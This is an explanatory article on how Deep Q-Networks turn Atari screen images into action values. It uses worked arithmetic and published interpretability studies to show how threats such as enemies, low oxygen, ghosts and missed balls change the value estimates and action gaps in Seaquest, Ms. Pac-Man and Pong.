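# What a Deep Q-Network learns from Atari games, and how its value estimates respond to threats

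## How a Deep Q-Network turns pixels into action values, and how danger enters them

A Deep Q-Network (DQN) is a neural network that learns to play video games from screen images and the score. It uses reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. A DQN takes the last few screen images as input and outputs one number for each joystick action. This number, called an action value or Q-value, is a prediction of how much reward the agent will collect if it takes that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. The agent usually takes the action with the highest number.

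The London company DeepMind developed the method. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained it on seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. It outscored all previous approaches on six of the games and a human expert on three. In 2015 the group published a larger version in *Nature*, with results on 49 games. "DQN" usually refers to this later version.

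*Dopamine* (Castro, Moitra and colleagues, 2018) describes several later changes to DQN. Double DQN corrected the learning rule, prioritized replay reused surprising experiences more often, dueling networks split the network's output in two, and other agents predicted a whole distribution of returns instead of one number. Rainbow combined several of these changes. DQN remains a standard reference point, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still includes exercises on computing its training target.

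The network receives no labels for objects such as submarines or ghosts, and no rule that collisions are bad. Most Atari games don't even take points away when the player dies. But a DQN still has to dodge to play well, so the numbers it computes must differ between safe and deadly situations. The arithmetic behind those numbers explains where the difference comes from and how large a response to a threat we should expect.

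### The games

The test bed is the Arcade Learning Environment, which Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) built around an Atari emulator so that a program can press the buttons and read the screen. The console is simple by modern standards, with 128 bytes of working memory. It draws a picture 160 pixels wide and 210 high, in 128 colours, 60 times a second. The joystick has three positions on each axis and one button, which makes 18 possible actions. The environment reads the score from the running game and gives the agent the change in score as its reward. An episode runs from a reset until the game is over.

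In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) cite the games' independent development as an advantage, because it kept researchers from biasing them towards a favourite method. The emulator is also useful for studying threats because it can save and restore any moment of play exactly, so a researcher can run the same second of a game twice with a different action each time.

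### From screen to joystick

Mnih and colleagues first simplified each colour frame by converting it to greyscale, shrinking it to 110×84 pixels and cropping it to an 84×84 square that roughly covers the playing area. They cropped it because their graphics-card software required square images. The 2015 version instead shrinks the whole screen to 84×84.

It also merges each frame with the one before it. Atari programmers often drew an object only on every second frame, because the slow glow of a 1970s television tube hid the flicker, and a program that reads single frames can miss such an object. In 2013, the agent missed the enemy lasers in Space Invaders this way. It chose a new action on every fourth frame and repeated it in between, and the lasers blinked with a period that made them invisible on the frames the network received. The team switched to every third frame for that game. A threat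 can't change the network's action values if it is missing from the input pixels.

The network receives a stack of four frames because a single still image doesn't show which way a ball is flying. Roderick, MacGlashan and Tellex (2017) rebuilt the agent and documented details that the original publication had left out. *Implementing the Deep Q-Network* specifies that the stack holds the last four frames on which the agent acted, not the last four that the console drew. The agent makes one decision every four frames, so the stack reaches back 12 frames, or a fifth of a second. Earlier events are missing from the input unless they left a trace on the screen. The whole input is 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 brightness values.

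Convolutional layers process this stack first. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small grids of weights. The layer slides each filter across the image, computes a weighted sum of the pixels under it at each position, and sets negative results to zero. One filter might learn to respond to a vertical edge and another to a small bright blob. Because a filter uses the same weights at every position, one that responds to a blob on the left also responds to it on the right. In the 2015 network, the first layer has 32 filters of 8×8 pixels that move four pixels at a time, which gives a 20×20 grid of responses for each filter. The second layer has 64 filters of 4×4 that move two steps at a time over that grid, and the third has 64 filters of 3×3 that move one step at a time. A unit in the third layer depends on a 36×36 patch of input pixels, slightly less than half the screen's width and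 height.

The last convolutional layer outputs 7 × 7 × 64 = 3,136 numbers. A dense layer of 512 units follows, and each unit takes a weighted sum of all 3,136 numbers. The output layer has one unit per action. The 2013 network has the same structure but is smaller.

| Stage | 2013: output size | 2013: parameters | 2015: output size | 2015: parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 20×20×16 | 4,112 | 20×20×32 | 8,224 |
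| Second convolution | 9×9×32 | 8,224 | 9×9×64 | 32,832 |
| Third convolution | none | none | 7×7×64 | 36,928 |
| Dense layer | 256 | 663,808 | 512 | 1,606,144 |
| Output, 18 actions | 18 | 4,626 | 18 | 9,234 |
| Total | | 680,770 | | 1,693,362 |

About 95% of the 1.69 million adjustable parameters in the 2015 network are in the dense layer. The filters can detect a blob-like shape at a certain place, but only the dense layer combines that with the positions of everything else to estimate how well the game is going. Networks for photographs usually include pooling layers, which blur exact positions, but DQN has none. *Graying the black box* (Zahavy, Baram and Mannor, 2016) connects this to the fact that a few pixels can change which move is right. In the submarine game Seaquest, a few pixels show whether the player has rescued a diver, which determines whether surfacing refills the air tank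 or costs a life.

A DQN has one output per action and computes all the action values at once from the same hidden activity, which makes them easy to compare in any situation. Some earlier networks took the action as part of the input and needed a separate pass for each action. A DQN's highest action value serves as its value estimate for the situation as a whole. The action gap is the difference between that value and another action's value.

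### How the predictions are trained

What the network learns to predict is the return, the sum of future rewards with each one discounted by how far off it is:

R = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

DQN uses a discount factor γ (gamma) of 0.99. At 15 decisions a second, a point earned one second from now counts for 0.86 of a point, and one earned 100 decisions from now, a little under seven seconds, counts for 0.37. *Observe and Look Further* (2018) treats γ = 0.99 as an effective planning horizon of 100 steps, compared with 1,000 steps for γ = 0.999. Researchers grade agents on the undiscounted score, but according to Machado and colleagues, agents generally score higher on that measure when they train on the discounted sum.

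Nobody has a table of correct returns to train on. DQN gets around this with the Bellman equation, which states that the best achievable return from a situation *s* after action *a* equals the immediate reward plus the discounted best return from whatever situation comes next:

Q\*(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q\*(s′, a′) ]

Here *s′* is the next situation, the maximum runs over the actions *a′* available there, and E stands for the average over whatever chance there is in the game. The training procedure turns this equation into a target for each remembered step of play:

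y = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) if play continues after the step

y = r if the step leads to a terminal state

A terminal state is one after which training counts no further reward, and θ⁻ is an older copy of the network's weights. Training adjusts the current weights so that the prediction Q(s, a) moves a little towards the target y.

This example uses numbers from an exercise in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A step brings a reward of 1, and the network estimates the best action value in the next situation at 5. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95. If the network had predicted 4.2, its prediction was 1.75 too low, and training raises it. If the same step instead ends in a terminal state, the target is just the reward of 1, so the prediction of 4.2 was 3.2 too high, and training lowers it.

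A network that learns from its own predictions can easily compound its errors, so several techniques keep training stable. The replay memory stores the last million steps of play, and training draws random batches of 32 from it. Successive frames of a game are nearly identical, and random sampling keeps long runs of them from dominating learning. The target network, the older copy θ⁻, stays fixed for 10,000 decisions at a time before the current weights replace it. The training algorithm that Mnih and colleagues published in 2013 had no separate target network. Roderick and colleagues report that in the original code, the agent plays 50,000 random steps before learning begins and then updates its weights only on every fourth decision.

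The agent explores using a rule called epsilon-greedy. With probability ε it takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimated value. In 2013 ε started at 1, fell to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there. Random moves sometimes get the agent killed, but these deaths don't lower the estimated value of the situations in which they happen, because the training target always assumes that the agent will take the highest-valued action at the next step. In principle, then, a DQN's values describe how well a player would do if it always chose the best action.

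The last device is reward clipping, which replaces every gain with +1 and every loss with −1 during training. Mnih and colleagues used it because scores run into the hundreds in one game and the tens of thousands in another, and they wanted a single learning rate for all the games. A large prize and a small one therefore give the network the same reward. A DQN's values are in these clipped units, so a value of 5 means roughly five scoring events, after discounting.

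The 2013 agent trained on 10 million frames, and the 2015 agent trained on 200 million per game. Machado and colleagues put the longer run at about 38 days of continuous play.

### How a threat lowers a value

A threat is an object or event that will end the agent's life or make it lose a point unless the agent acts. As Roderick and colleagues note, almost all Atari games give only positive rewards. When a shark hits the submarine, the score doesn't change, so the reward for that step is zero, the same as for a step on which nothing happens. Clipping can't turn that zero into a penalty. Death can be distinguished only through the training target, which leaves out expected future reward at a terminal state.

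Suppose the agent scores one clipped point every 20 decisions, or 0.05 per decision on average. If this goes on indefinitely, the return is 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5. If the agent is certain to die after *k* more decisions, the sum stops after *k* terms, and the return is 5 × (1 − 0.99ᵏ).

| Decisions until certain death | Time at 15 decisions a second | Return | Fall from 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.7 s | 0.48 | 4.52 |
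| 50 | 3.3 s | 1.97 | 3.03 |
| 100 | 6.7 s | 3.17 | 1.83 |
| 300 | 20 s | 4.75 | 0.25 |

So if an agent is certain to die soon, its value should fall towards zero over the last several seconds, steeply at the end. Even a certain death barely lowers the value when it is 20 seconds away. If death is uncertain, the drop is proportional to its probability. For example, a 20% chance of dying in 10 decisions lowers the value from 5 to about 4.1.

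The drop in value is also never larger than what the agent stood to gain, because death carries no penalty and only cancels future points. An untrained network scores almost nothing, so its targets for a fatal step and a harmless one are nearly the same. The difference grows as the agent improves. A strong DQN's value estimate should therefore drop more than a weak one's in response to the same enemy, because it starts higher.

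This all applies to deaths the agent can't avoid, but most threats in these games are avoidable. Suppose an enemy will hit the player in 30 decisions, and getting out of the way takes five. For the first 25 decisions, every action value stays near 5 because the agent can still step aside later. At the last moment when escape is possible, the action that starts the escape is still worth about 5, but any other action is worth only about 0.25, the value of five more decisions of scoring. The action gap jumps from nearly zero to about 4.75, while the highest action value, which is also the value estimate for the situation, doesn't change.

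I suspect this is easy to get wrong when looking at a plot.

A value curve can stay flat even when the network registers a threat, if it has a way out, and only a comparison between the actions would reveal this. Roderick and colleagues show the pattern in a DQN trained on Breakout, where a paddle must keep a ball in play. The action values were very similar when the ball was still some way off and every action was safe, but much further apart when only a move to the left could save the ball.

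The gaps between action values are usually small, because a single action lasts a fifteenth of a second and the next one can usually undo it. When a gap is tiny, a small prediction error can make the wrong action rank highest. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) addressed this problem by changing the learning rule to widen the gaps, and scores rose on most games.

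These figures assume exact learning, but a real DQN has to learn from rare examples. If a life lasts 30 seconds, or 450 decisions, one step in 450 in the replay memory ends in death, and only about one in 14 batches of 32 steps includes a death. The effect of a death also spreads slowly to earlier steps. Training first lowers the value of the fatal step itself. The target for the step before it comes from the frozen copy of the network, which doesn't include the drop until the next refresh. If the network stored a separate value for every situation, the effect would move back one decision per refresh, and a warning 50 decisions ahead would take 500,000 decisions of training, about 1% of the 2015 agent's total. In practice, similar situations share weights, which can speed this up but can also lower the values of situations that are safe.

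### Lives, game over and lost points

The example assumed that death is a terminal state, but that depends on a setting. Many Atari games give the player several lives. During training, the *Nature* agent treated the loss of any life as the end of an episode, though Machado and colleagues note that its evaluation games ran to the real end. Castro and colleagues describe this as putting artificial episode boundaries in the replay memory. The game can continue with the next life, but the target for the step that loses a life includes no estimate of future rewards.

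Without this device, the return falls much less before a death. Suppose that only the end of the game is terminal, and that a new life with the same prospects begins two seconds (30 decisions) after the old one ends. With death 10 decisions away, the return is then 5 − 5 × 0.99¹⁰ × (1 − 0.99³⁰), or 3.82, compared with 0.48 before. The agent loses little more than two seconds of scoring. The death also brings the end of the game nearer, but if the remaining life lasts another 30 seconds, discounting reduces the weight of that end to about a hundredth. On the last life, the return 10 decisions before death is 0.48 again, because that death ends the game.

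This fits what people who train these agents report. Machado and colleagues write that agents often have difficulty learning the significance of losing a life when only game over ends an episode, and *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) gives the same reason for ending episodes at each lost life. Roderick and colleagues compared the two settings by training their DQN both ways. On Breakout, the version that ended episodes at life loss improved much faster, and the other caught up about halfway through training but had more erratic scores. On Seaquest, which has more moving objects and longer episodes, the life-loss version stayed well ahead throughout.

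Machado and colleagues still recommend the game-over signal alone. A life counter is information about the particular game, which a general learner ideally wouldn't need, and using it lowers scores in some games. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) also classes it as game-specific prior knowledge. Researchers never settled on one convention. Castro and colleagues report that the published versions of DQN and three successors all used life loss, but their own software defaults to game over. They found that the choice can change reported scores dramatically, although less so for DQN. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) rejects any comparison between agents that receive life information and agents that don't.

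Whether training treats a lost life as the end of an episode affects how to interpret a DQN's values, even when the scores are similar either way. It determines whether a hit on the first of three lives should push the value towards zero or barely lower it. In 2013, Mnih and colleagues defined the return up to the step at which the game terminates and didn't mention lives, so it's unclear how much losing a life affected that first network's values.

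With the life-loss signal, dying removes the agent's future return and carries no other penalty, so Roderick and colleagues overstate the signal's effect when they describe it as telling the agent to avoid death "at all costs". An agent that scores only once every 200 decisions has a value of 0.5, so an action that wins a point and ends its life (target 1) is better than staying alive. *Observe and Look Further* more carefully states that the setting makes an agent risk averse because an action that ends the episode has a value of 0. This holds only where the alternative is better than 0. In a game that subtracts points, an agent that expects to keep losing them would do better if the episode ended.

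Pong is a familiar example of a game with negative rewards. The agent receives −1 whenever the opponent gets the ball past its paddle. The game has no lives, but a missed ball lowers the values directly, without relying on terminal states. A lost point contributes −0.90 to the return if it lies 10 decisions ahead, −0.61 if it lies 50 ahead, and −0.37 if it lies 100 ahead. Unlike the loss of a life, this penalty doesn't depend on how well the agent has been scoring, so even the network of a poor player can learn from a miss. The penalty can also make values negative. In a game with only positive rewards, no true return is negative, so a negative prediction is an error, though predictions that are too high are more common.

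### Looking inside a trained network

The simplest method is the value trace, which plots a trained agent's value estimate at every step over time, next to screenshots of the game. Mnih and colleagues published the first one for a DQN, covering 30 frames of Seaquest. A trace shows when the prediction changed but not which object on the screen changed it. If it plots only the highest action value, threats that the agent can still escape won't show up.

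A t-SNE map shows which game situations the network represents similarly. Zahavy and colleagues recorded the activity of the 512 units in the last hidden layer for 120,000 situations and compressed each record to 50 numbers with a standard linear method. They then ran t-SNE, an algorithm that places each situation as a dot on a plane and puts those with similar activity close together, so two screens that look quite different can be neighbours. They coloured the dots by predicted value, or by facts such as the enemy's position or the number of lives left. Closeness between dots is much more informative than the distance between far-apart clusters.

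To make a gradient saliency map, a researcher computes how much one chosen output would change if each of the 28,224 input values became very slightly brighter, then lays the result over the game image. Zahavy and colleagues made such maps for their DQNs to find the pixels that most affect the value prediction. A bright spot on an enemy means that the output is sensitive to tiny changes there. The gradient may be a poor guide to what the network would predict if the enemy were removed, because that is a large change.

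## Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man: enemies as points and enemies as danger

Mnih and colleagues traced the network's value estimates over 30 frames of Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and rescues divers before the air runs out. The 30 frames span half a second on the console, or two seconds if the count includes only the frames on which the agent acted. Near the start, an enemy appears on the left of the screen, and the value estimate jumps. The agent fires a torpedo, and the estimate peaks as the torpedo is about to hit. After the enemy disappears, the estimate falls back to roughly its original level.

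In this scene, an approaching enemy raises the network's value estimate. The enemy could destroy the submarine, but it is also worth points, and the points affect the prediction more than the danger does.

The shape of the curve follows from the definition of the return. Suppose the value is 5 with no enemy in sight, which already includes the expected reward from enemies that usually turn up later. Then an extra enemy appears, and the agent will hit it in ten decisions. Discounting reduces the clipped reward of 1 to 0.90, so the estimate should jump to 5.90. It then rises towards 6 as the torpedo approaches and drops back to 5 after the hit. If three in ten shots from that distance miss, the first jump is 0.63, and the other 0.37 comes when the hit is certain.

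The value estimate drops at the end because it covers only future rewards, and the point for this enemy is now in the score, so the drop doesn't mean that the agent is worse off.

### When an enemy should raise the estimate

Take the value of 5 again, and an enemy worth 1. Suppose the encounter can end in only two ways. With probability 1 − p the agent hits the enemy, and its return is 5 + 1 = 6. With probability p the enemy kills the agent, and its return is 0, because training treats the death as a terminal state. Leaving out the small effect of discounting over a short encounter, the expected return is

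6 × (1 − p)

This is more than 5 when p, the chance of dying, is below 1/6, or about 17%. A correct estimate therefore rises when the enemy appears if p is below 1/6 and falls if p is above it. At exactly 1/6, the estimate doesn't change, even though the agent could be about to die.

For any starting value V, the break-even chance of dying is 1/(V + 1):

| Value before the enemy appears | Break-even chance of dying |
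|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 17% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 20 | 5% |

An agent that rarely scores loses little by dying, so almost any enemy it can shoot improves its prospects. For an agent with a value of 20, a one-in-twenty chance of dying cancels the gain from the enemy. Mnih and colleagues tracked the average highest action value on a fixed set of Seaquest screens and found that it rose smoothly during training. The break-even chance of dying on those screens should therefore have fallen as the agent learned. But a better agent also dies less often, so it isn't obvious whether the same enemy would raise its estimate by more or less.

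In practice, the submarine can also move aside and let the enemy swim past, which leaves the return at 5. With this third outcome included, the estimate should rise if hitting the enemy is more than five times as likely as dying.

The break-even chance depends on whether losing a life counts as terminal. If only game over is terminal and a new life begins two seconds after the old one ends, the return after a death is about 3.70 instead of 0, and the break-even chance rises from 17% to 43%. Either figure could apply to the agent in the trace, since the 2013 paper doesn't mention lives.

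### What one short trace leaves open

The trace covers a single encounter, which the researchers chose and which ended well for the agent. They published no similar trace of an enemy that killed the submarine, or of one that came from behind while the agent was fighting another. The rise is not evidence that the network ignored the danger, because a rise of 0.9 could be 0.9 for the points with nothing subtracted for danger, or 1.0 for the points with 0.1 subtracted.

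The same curve could also come from a network that raised its estimate whenever a new object, even a diver, entered from the left. Ruling this out would require replaying the scene with the enemy removed or replaced. The trace does support the narrower conclusion Mnih and colleagues drew, that the network can learn how value changes over "a reasonably complex sequence of events".

The agent's scores suggest it had learned to shoot and not much else. It averaged 1,705 points, equivalent to about 85 enemies at the opening rate of 20 points each, while the human expert's median was 28,010. A network with that record could be expected to estimate a higher value when an enemy is in range, because shooting it earns points.

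### Oxygen, enemies and divers on the Seaquest map

The t-SNE maps that Zahavy and colleagues made cover far more play than one trace. For each of 120,000 situations, the researchers stored a trained DQN's hidden activity and action values, the gradients for saliency maps, and the screen image. They also wrote code for each game to extract facts from the raw frames. For Seaquest, these were the submarine's position and direction, the oxygen level, the number of enemies, the divers available and collected, and the lives left.

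Neither the DQN nor the t-SNE algorithm received these facts as input, so if dots with the same oxygen level lie together, the grouping comes from the network's own activity. The researchers clicked on the dots to view the game screens, drew arrows to show the moves from one situation to the next, and marked clusters by hand.

They then automated the last step, using a procedure also described in a companion paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers Internal Models* (Baram, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016). They used a version of k-means, which divides points into a chosen number of groups around their averages. Their version also took into account the situations just before and after each one, so moments close together in play tended to end up in the same group. They tried between 15 and 25 groups and chose the best model on four criteria, including how well it reproduced the DQN's values. None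 of 10,000 models built from random groupings scored better on any of the criteria.

The automatic grouping used each situation's two map coordinates and the DQN's value estimate, so situations in the same group have similar values partly by construction. The map's layout is also partly tied to value, because the map is built from the same 512 hidden units whose weighted sums give the network's action values. The map is more informative when it separates situations by something that neither the grouping algorithm nor the output layer received directly, such as oxygen.

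The two main divisions in Seaquest were oxygen and whether the submarine carried a diver. Some smaller clusters held screens where the oxygen bar flickers because the tank is nearly empty, and others held screens where the tank is refilling.

Zahavy and colleagues report that the value estimates were highly correlated with the remaining oxygen and with the number of enemies present. They give no coefficient and don't state the direction, but the natural reading is that the estimates were higher when more enemies were present, which agrees with the trace. Across thousands of screens, this DQN's estimates seem to have reflected enemies mainly as a source of points. But a correlation in recorded play is weaker evidence than an experiment, because other things on the screen may change along with the number of enemies.

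Low oxygen is a threat that, unlike enemies, offers no points. A bar on the screen shows how much oxygen is left, and the player dies when it runs out. If the submarine can't refill its tank, death comes at a predictable time, and the return should fall as that time approaches. The correlation with oxygen fits this pattern and is the clearest sign in the Seaquest results that a danger lowers a plain DQN's value estimate.

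The value estimate may have followed the oxygen bar more closely than the agent's real prospects. A submarine that carries a diver and is about to reach the surface will soon have a full tank, so its estimated value should recover before the tank fills. Zahavy and colleagues found no such rise in situations close to refuelling.

### Why the divers had no value

The value estimate did not rise when a diver was available or when the agent collected one. The agent never collected more than two divers and never explored the bottom of the screen. It scored about 5,000, while human experts, who try to collect divers, score about 100,000.

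The rules explain much of this. At the start, an enemy is worth 20 points and a rescued diver 50, but the player receives the points for divers only after bringing six to the surface. Each time, enemies become worth 10 points more, up to 90, and divers 50 more, up to 1,000. Reward clipping removes these increases, because an enemy worth 20 points and one worth 90 both count as 1.

The delay reduces the reward even further. Suppose a full rescue takes another 20 seconds, or 300 decisions, and each of the six divers brings a separate clipped reward. Discounting reduces the total of 6 to about 0.29, while an enemy in range is worth nearly 1. This agent never had more than two divers on board, so it had little or no experience of a full rescue from which to learn even that 0.29.

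The diver still affected what the agent did. As its oxygen ran low, the agent climbed towards the surface. It surfaced and refilled the tank if it had a diver, but otherwise stopped just below the surface and kept shooting, because the agent loses a life if it surfaces without a diver. Situations with a collected diver also had their own clusters on the map. So the network represented the diver and used it to choose an action, although the highest action value hardly changed. As with an avoidable threat, the effect would be in the gap between action values, since the final move up to the surface should have a much lower value without a diver.

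The agent had learned this imperfectly. In one region of the map it went up for air while it still had plenty left.

Zahavy and colleagues also published three saliency maps of screens with a diver. In one, the diver stands out and the agent shoots at it. In another, both the diver and an enemy stand out, and in the third the diver doesn't. They conclude that the agent hadn't understood what divers are for and sometimes treated one as an enemy. The network may well have confused the two, since both are small objects that move across the water. But it may instead never have learned a reason to hold fire, because the scoring they describe doesn't penalise a wasted torpedo. Three screens aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

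### Terminal states on the map

Zahavy and colleagues found that in each game they mapped this way, all the terminal states lay in a single region. The opening screens also formed their own regions, where the network's value estimates were wrong. In Seaquest, the terminal region had several parts, matching successive stages: the submarine turns black and white, then a spray of drops replaces it, then it disappears.

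These are the frames of the death animation. The network could recognise them from the changed drawing of the submarine, and by then no action could save the submarine. The region is evidence that the network learned to tell the end of play from the rest of the game, as the special training target for terminal states requires. It isn't evidence that the network foresaw the death, because for that the values would have to fall while the submarine still looked normal.

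Another experiment comes closer to testing foresight. Zahavy and colleagues built their cluster model from 100 games and compared how play moved between clusters in the best and worst games. They then followed 60 new games and used what they called an eject button, stopping any game as soon as its moves between clusters looked more like those of the worst games. Baram and colleagues report that the Seaquest games that weren't stopped averaged 6,780 points, compared with 5,641 for all 60.

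The average rose because games that were going badly were left out, not because the agent played better. Still, the 20% gain means that the route through the map carried some information about how a game would end. In Pacman the gain was only 4.7%, from 230 points to 241.

### Ghosts and bonus bricks in Pacman

Zahavy and colleagues describe a Pacman with two ghosts, while the Ms. Pac-Man in the studies below has four. In their version, the player moves through a maze and earns 1 point for each brick. Four bonus bricks, one in each corner, give 5 points and make the ghosts harmless for a short time. A bonus box worth 100 points occasionally appears. An episode ends when a ghost catches the player or when no bricks are left.

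The map divided mainly by the number of bricks left and the player's location. The agent collected the bonus bricks at very regular times and in a fixed order: bottom left, top right, bottom right, top left. The researchers concluded that it followed a route through the maze while avoiding the ghosts.

Because rewards are clipped during training, a bonus brick counts as 1, the same as any other brick, so its extra 4 points can't explain why the agent heads for the corners. Collecting a bonus brick also stops the ghosts from killing the player for a while. If the network had learned this, its value estimates would be higher just after a bonus brick because the danger had gone. The route may also have worked well for other reasons, such as the bricks along the way, and the published results don't separate these explanations.

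Zahavy and colleagues describe one cluster as situations in which the agent hides from the ghosts in the top-left corner. This is the most direct sign of avoidance in their Pacman results, but "hiding" is their interpretation of what they saw on the screens. The top-left corner is also where the tour of bonus bricks ends. The agent might linger there because it had learned that the corner was safe, or because the remaining bricks were so far away that every action had nearly the same value.

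A plot of value against the distance to the nearest ghost would help decide between these. The researchers computed that distance using a measure they wrote themselves, not one they found inside the network. It adds the horizontal and vertical distances from the player and ignores walls, so a ghost behind a wall counts as close even if it needs several seconds to get around. Their published Pacman maps show values and remaining bricks, but their analysis doesn't report how the value estimate changes as a ghost approaches.

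Situations with a visible bonus box formed another cluster, with lower values. Zahavy and colleagues attribute this to reward clipping, which makes the 100-point box worth the same as a 1-point brick. Clipping explains why the box doesn't raise the estimate much, but not why the values are lower than elsewhere, since an extra reward of 1 should still raise them slightly. One guess is that the box tends to appear when few bricks remain.

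### Agents built to predict or separate danger

Other researchers have built agents whose responses to ghosts are easier to interpret. These agents differ from a plain DQN in relevant ways, so their results show what a value-learning agent can represent but are only indirect evidence of what a DQN does.

Oh, Singh and Lee (2017), in *Value Prediction Network*, trained an agent that looks a few moves ahead. One part of the network turns the screen into a compact internal state. A second part predicts how an action changes that state, a third predicts the reward, and a fourth estimates the value of the state that results. The agent never predicts future screens. On Atari it chose a new action every ten frames and looked three actions ahead, which is half a second of play. For a given sequence of three actions, its estimate is

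r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + γ³·V(s₄)

where the r terms are the three predicted rewards and V(s₄) is the estimated value of the state after them.

In one Ms. Pac-Man example, the sequence that moved towards a ghost had the lowest estimate. Moving right also had a low estimate, because the player had already eaten some of the pellets there. The sequences that went left and down collected pellets away from the ghost and had higher estimates. Meeting a ghost doesn't subtract points, so the danger can lower the estimate only through rewards the agent misses, either within the half-second or in the final term.

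In a Seaquest example from the same agent, an enemy could mean either points or death, depending on what the agent did next. Of the sequences that began from one starting screen, the one with the highest estimate had the submarine move down and to the right while firing, and it killed the enemy. In the sequence with the lowest estimate, the submarine moved up and then right, and the enemy killed it. A single value for the whole screen can't express this difference between actions.

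In another Seaquest scene, the tank was almost empty, and the network gave higher estimates to going up to refill it than to going down to kill enemies. The need for air outweighed the points. This is compatible with Zahavy and colleagues' finding that their DQN's values didn't rise near refuelling, because they compared different situations, while Oh and colleagues compared actions within the same situation. A network could prefer going up for air and still give every option a low value.

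Oh and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations and didn't measure how often the estimates were sensible. In Seaquest, their agent averaged 5,628 points against 2,951 for their DQN, but in Ms. Pac-Man the DQN was slightly ahead, with 2,804 against 2,689. Judging by the scores, predicting half a second ahead gave no advantage against ghosts. They trained their DQN with a different procedure from the 2015 agent's and let it act only on every tenth frame.

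*Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) divided value prediction among the objects in Ms. Pac-Man. The network has a separate output, or head, for each object that can bring a reward or a penalty, and each head learns action values for its own object alone. The agent then adds up the values from all the heads to choose a move.

The design gives each of the four ghosts two heads, one for when it is normal and one for when it is blue. Ghosts turn blue for a short time after the player eats a power pellet, and the player can then eat them for extra points. Because the design treats a blue ghost as a different object, no head has to represent both the danger from a ghost and the points for eating it. A plain DQN must represent both in the same action values, and its greyscale input lets it distinguish blue ghosts from normal ones only by brightness and shape.

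The designers also added a reward of −1,000 for touching a ghost. The game subtracts no points for this, and DQN's clipping would have reduced the penalty to −1. The values from the normal ghosts' heads also get a separate weight in the final sum, so the designers could set how much the danger counted. In this agent, anyone can see how much each ghost lowers the value of each move. But those numbers depend on the penalty the designers added, so they aren't evidence of whether a DQN would learn anything similar from the score alone.

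### Removing a ghost from the picture

A more direct way to find out what an object does to a prediction is to erase it and run the network again. In 2018, Iyer, Li and colleagues, in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, did this for Ms. Pac-Man. They located each object by comparing the screen with small sample images, a technique called template matching. They then painted over one object at a time in the background colour and computed

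w = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

where *a* is the action the agent chose on the original screen. A positive w marks a "good" object, which adds to the predicted return. A negative w marks a "bad" one, because the prediction improves once the object is gone. Suppose the value of going right is 4.5 with a ghost in the corridor and 5.0 without it. The ghost's w is then −0.5. An object saliency map shades each object according to its w.

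This method measures the effect of removing the whole ghost, which a gradient map does not do. The published example came from a Double DQN rather than a plain DQN. For that screen, the object map picked out separate objects, while the pixel map showed only a vague region of influence.

The method calculates w only for the chosen action *a*, so this kind of object map can leave out the threat that led to the choice. Suppose a ghost comes from the left and the agent escapes to the right. Going right is worth about 5 with or without the ghost, so the ghost's w is close to 0, even though the ghost is the reason for the move. Its effect would appear in the value of going left, which the method doesn't compute. A researcher could find such threats by repeating the calculation for the actions that the agent rejected.

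Iyer and colleagues give no measured w for ghosts, so their study doesn't establish how strongly a ghost lowered the predictions. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), a newer analysis that includes a DQN on Ms. Pac-Man, doesn't show this either, because it assigns influence to 16 internal features with no known meaning.

Iyer and colleagues tested whether people could use the maps. The 40 participants watched clips of an agent that received the positions of recognised objects as extra input and was trained on rescaled rather than clipped rewards. In the first task, participants judged whether a set of object maps belonged to the clip they had just seen. They were right 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the second, they predicted the agent's next move from either object maps or ordinary screenshots. The two groups were right 58.0% and 56.5% of the time, which was not a significant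 difference.

The groups differed significantly on three of the ten test clips. The screenshot group did better on one and the object-map group on two. In one of those two, Ms. Pac-Man was moving down and could turn left towards a cherry or carry on towards some pellets. In the screenshot group, 75% expected her to turn left, and nearly all of them mentioned the cherry. In the object-map group, 60% correctly expected her to keep going down, where the map had dark shading on the pellets. Iyer and colleagues warn against describing such an agent in human terms, as seeking food and avoiding ghosts, when it has only learned to maximise its reward.

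## Pong and Enduro: the values of single actions as a miss or a crash comes near

The Seaquest trace plots only the highest action value, so it can't show a threat that the agent can still escape. Pong poses such a threat every time the ball flies towards the agent's side, because the agent will lose a point unless its paddle reaches the ball in time.

### The action gap as the ball arrives

In a simplified rally, the ball will reach the agent's side in *n* decisions, and the paddle must move up five steps to meet it. If the paddle gets there, the agent wins the point 30 decisions after the hit. Not counting later points, a return is worth 0.99ⁿ⁺³⁰ and a miss is worth −0.99ⁿ.

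An action's value is the return expected if the best actions follow it, so one wrong press does no harm while there is time to correct it. In each row of this table, the paddle is five steps below where it needs to be. After one press of "down", it needs six steps up and has one fewer decision in which to make them.

| Decisions until the ball arrives | Up | Stay | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
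| 7 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.70 | −0.94 |
| 5 | 0.70 | −0.95 | −0.95 |
| 4 | −0.96 | −0.96 | −0.96 |

The highest action value rises slowly as the ball approaches, because the expected win is getting closer. It falls only in the last row, when the point is already lost. The value of "down" turns negative two decisions earlier, while the agent can still avoid losing the point.

Researchers, including Bellemare and colleagues, usually define the action gap as the best action value minus the second-best. With six decisions left, that gap is zero because staying put is as good as moving up, even though moving down loses the point. Comparing the best action with each of the others is a better way to find threats, and it gives a gap of 1.64 for "down".

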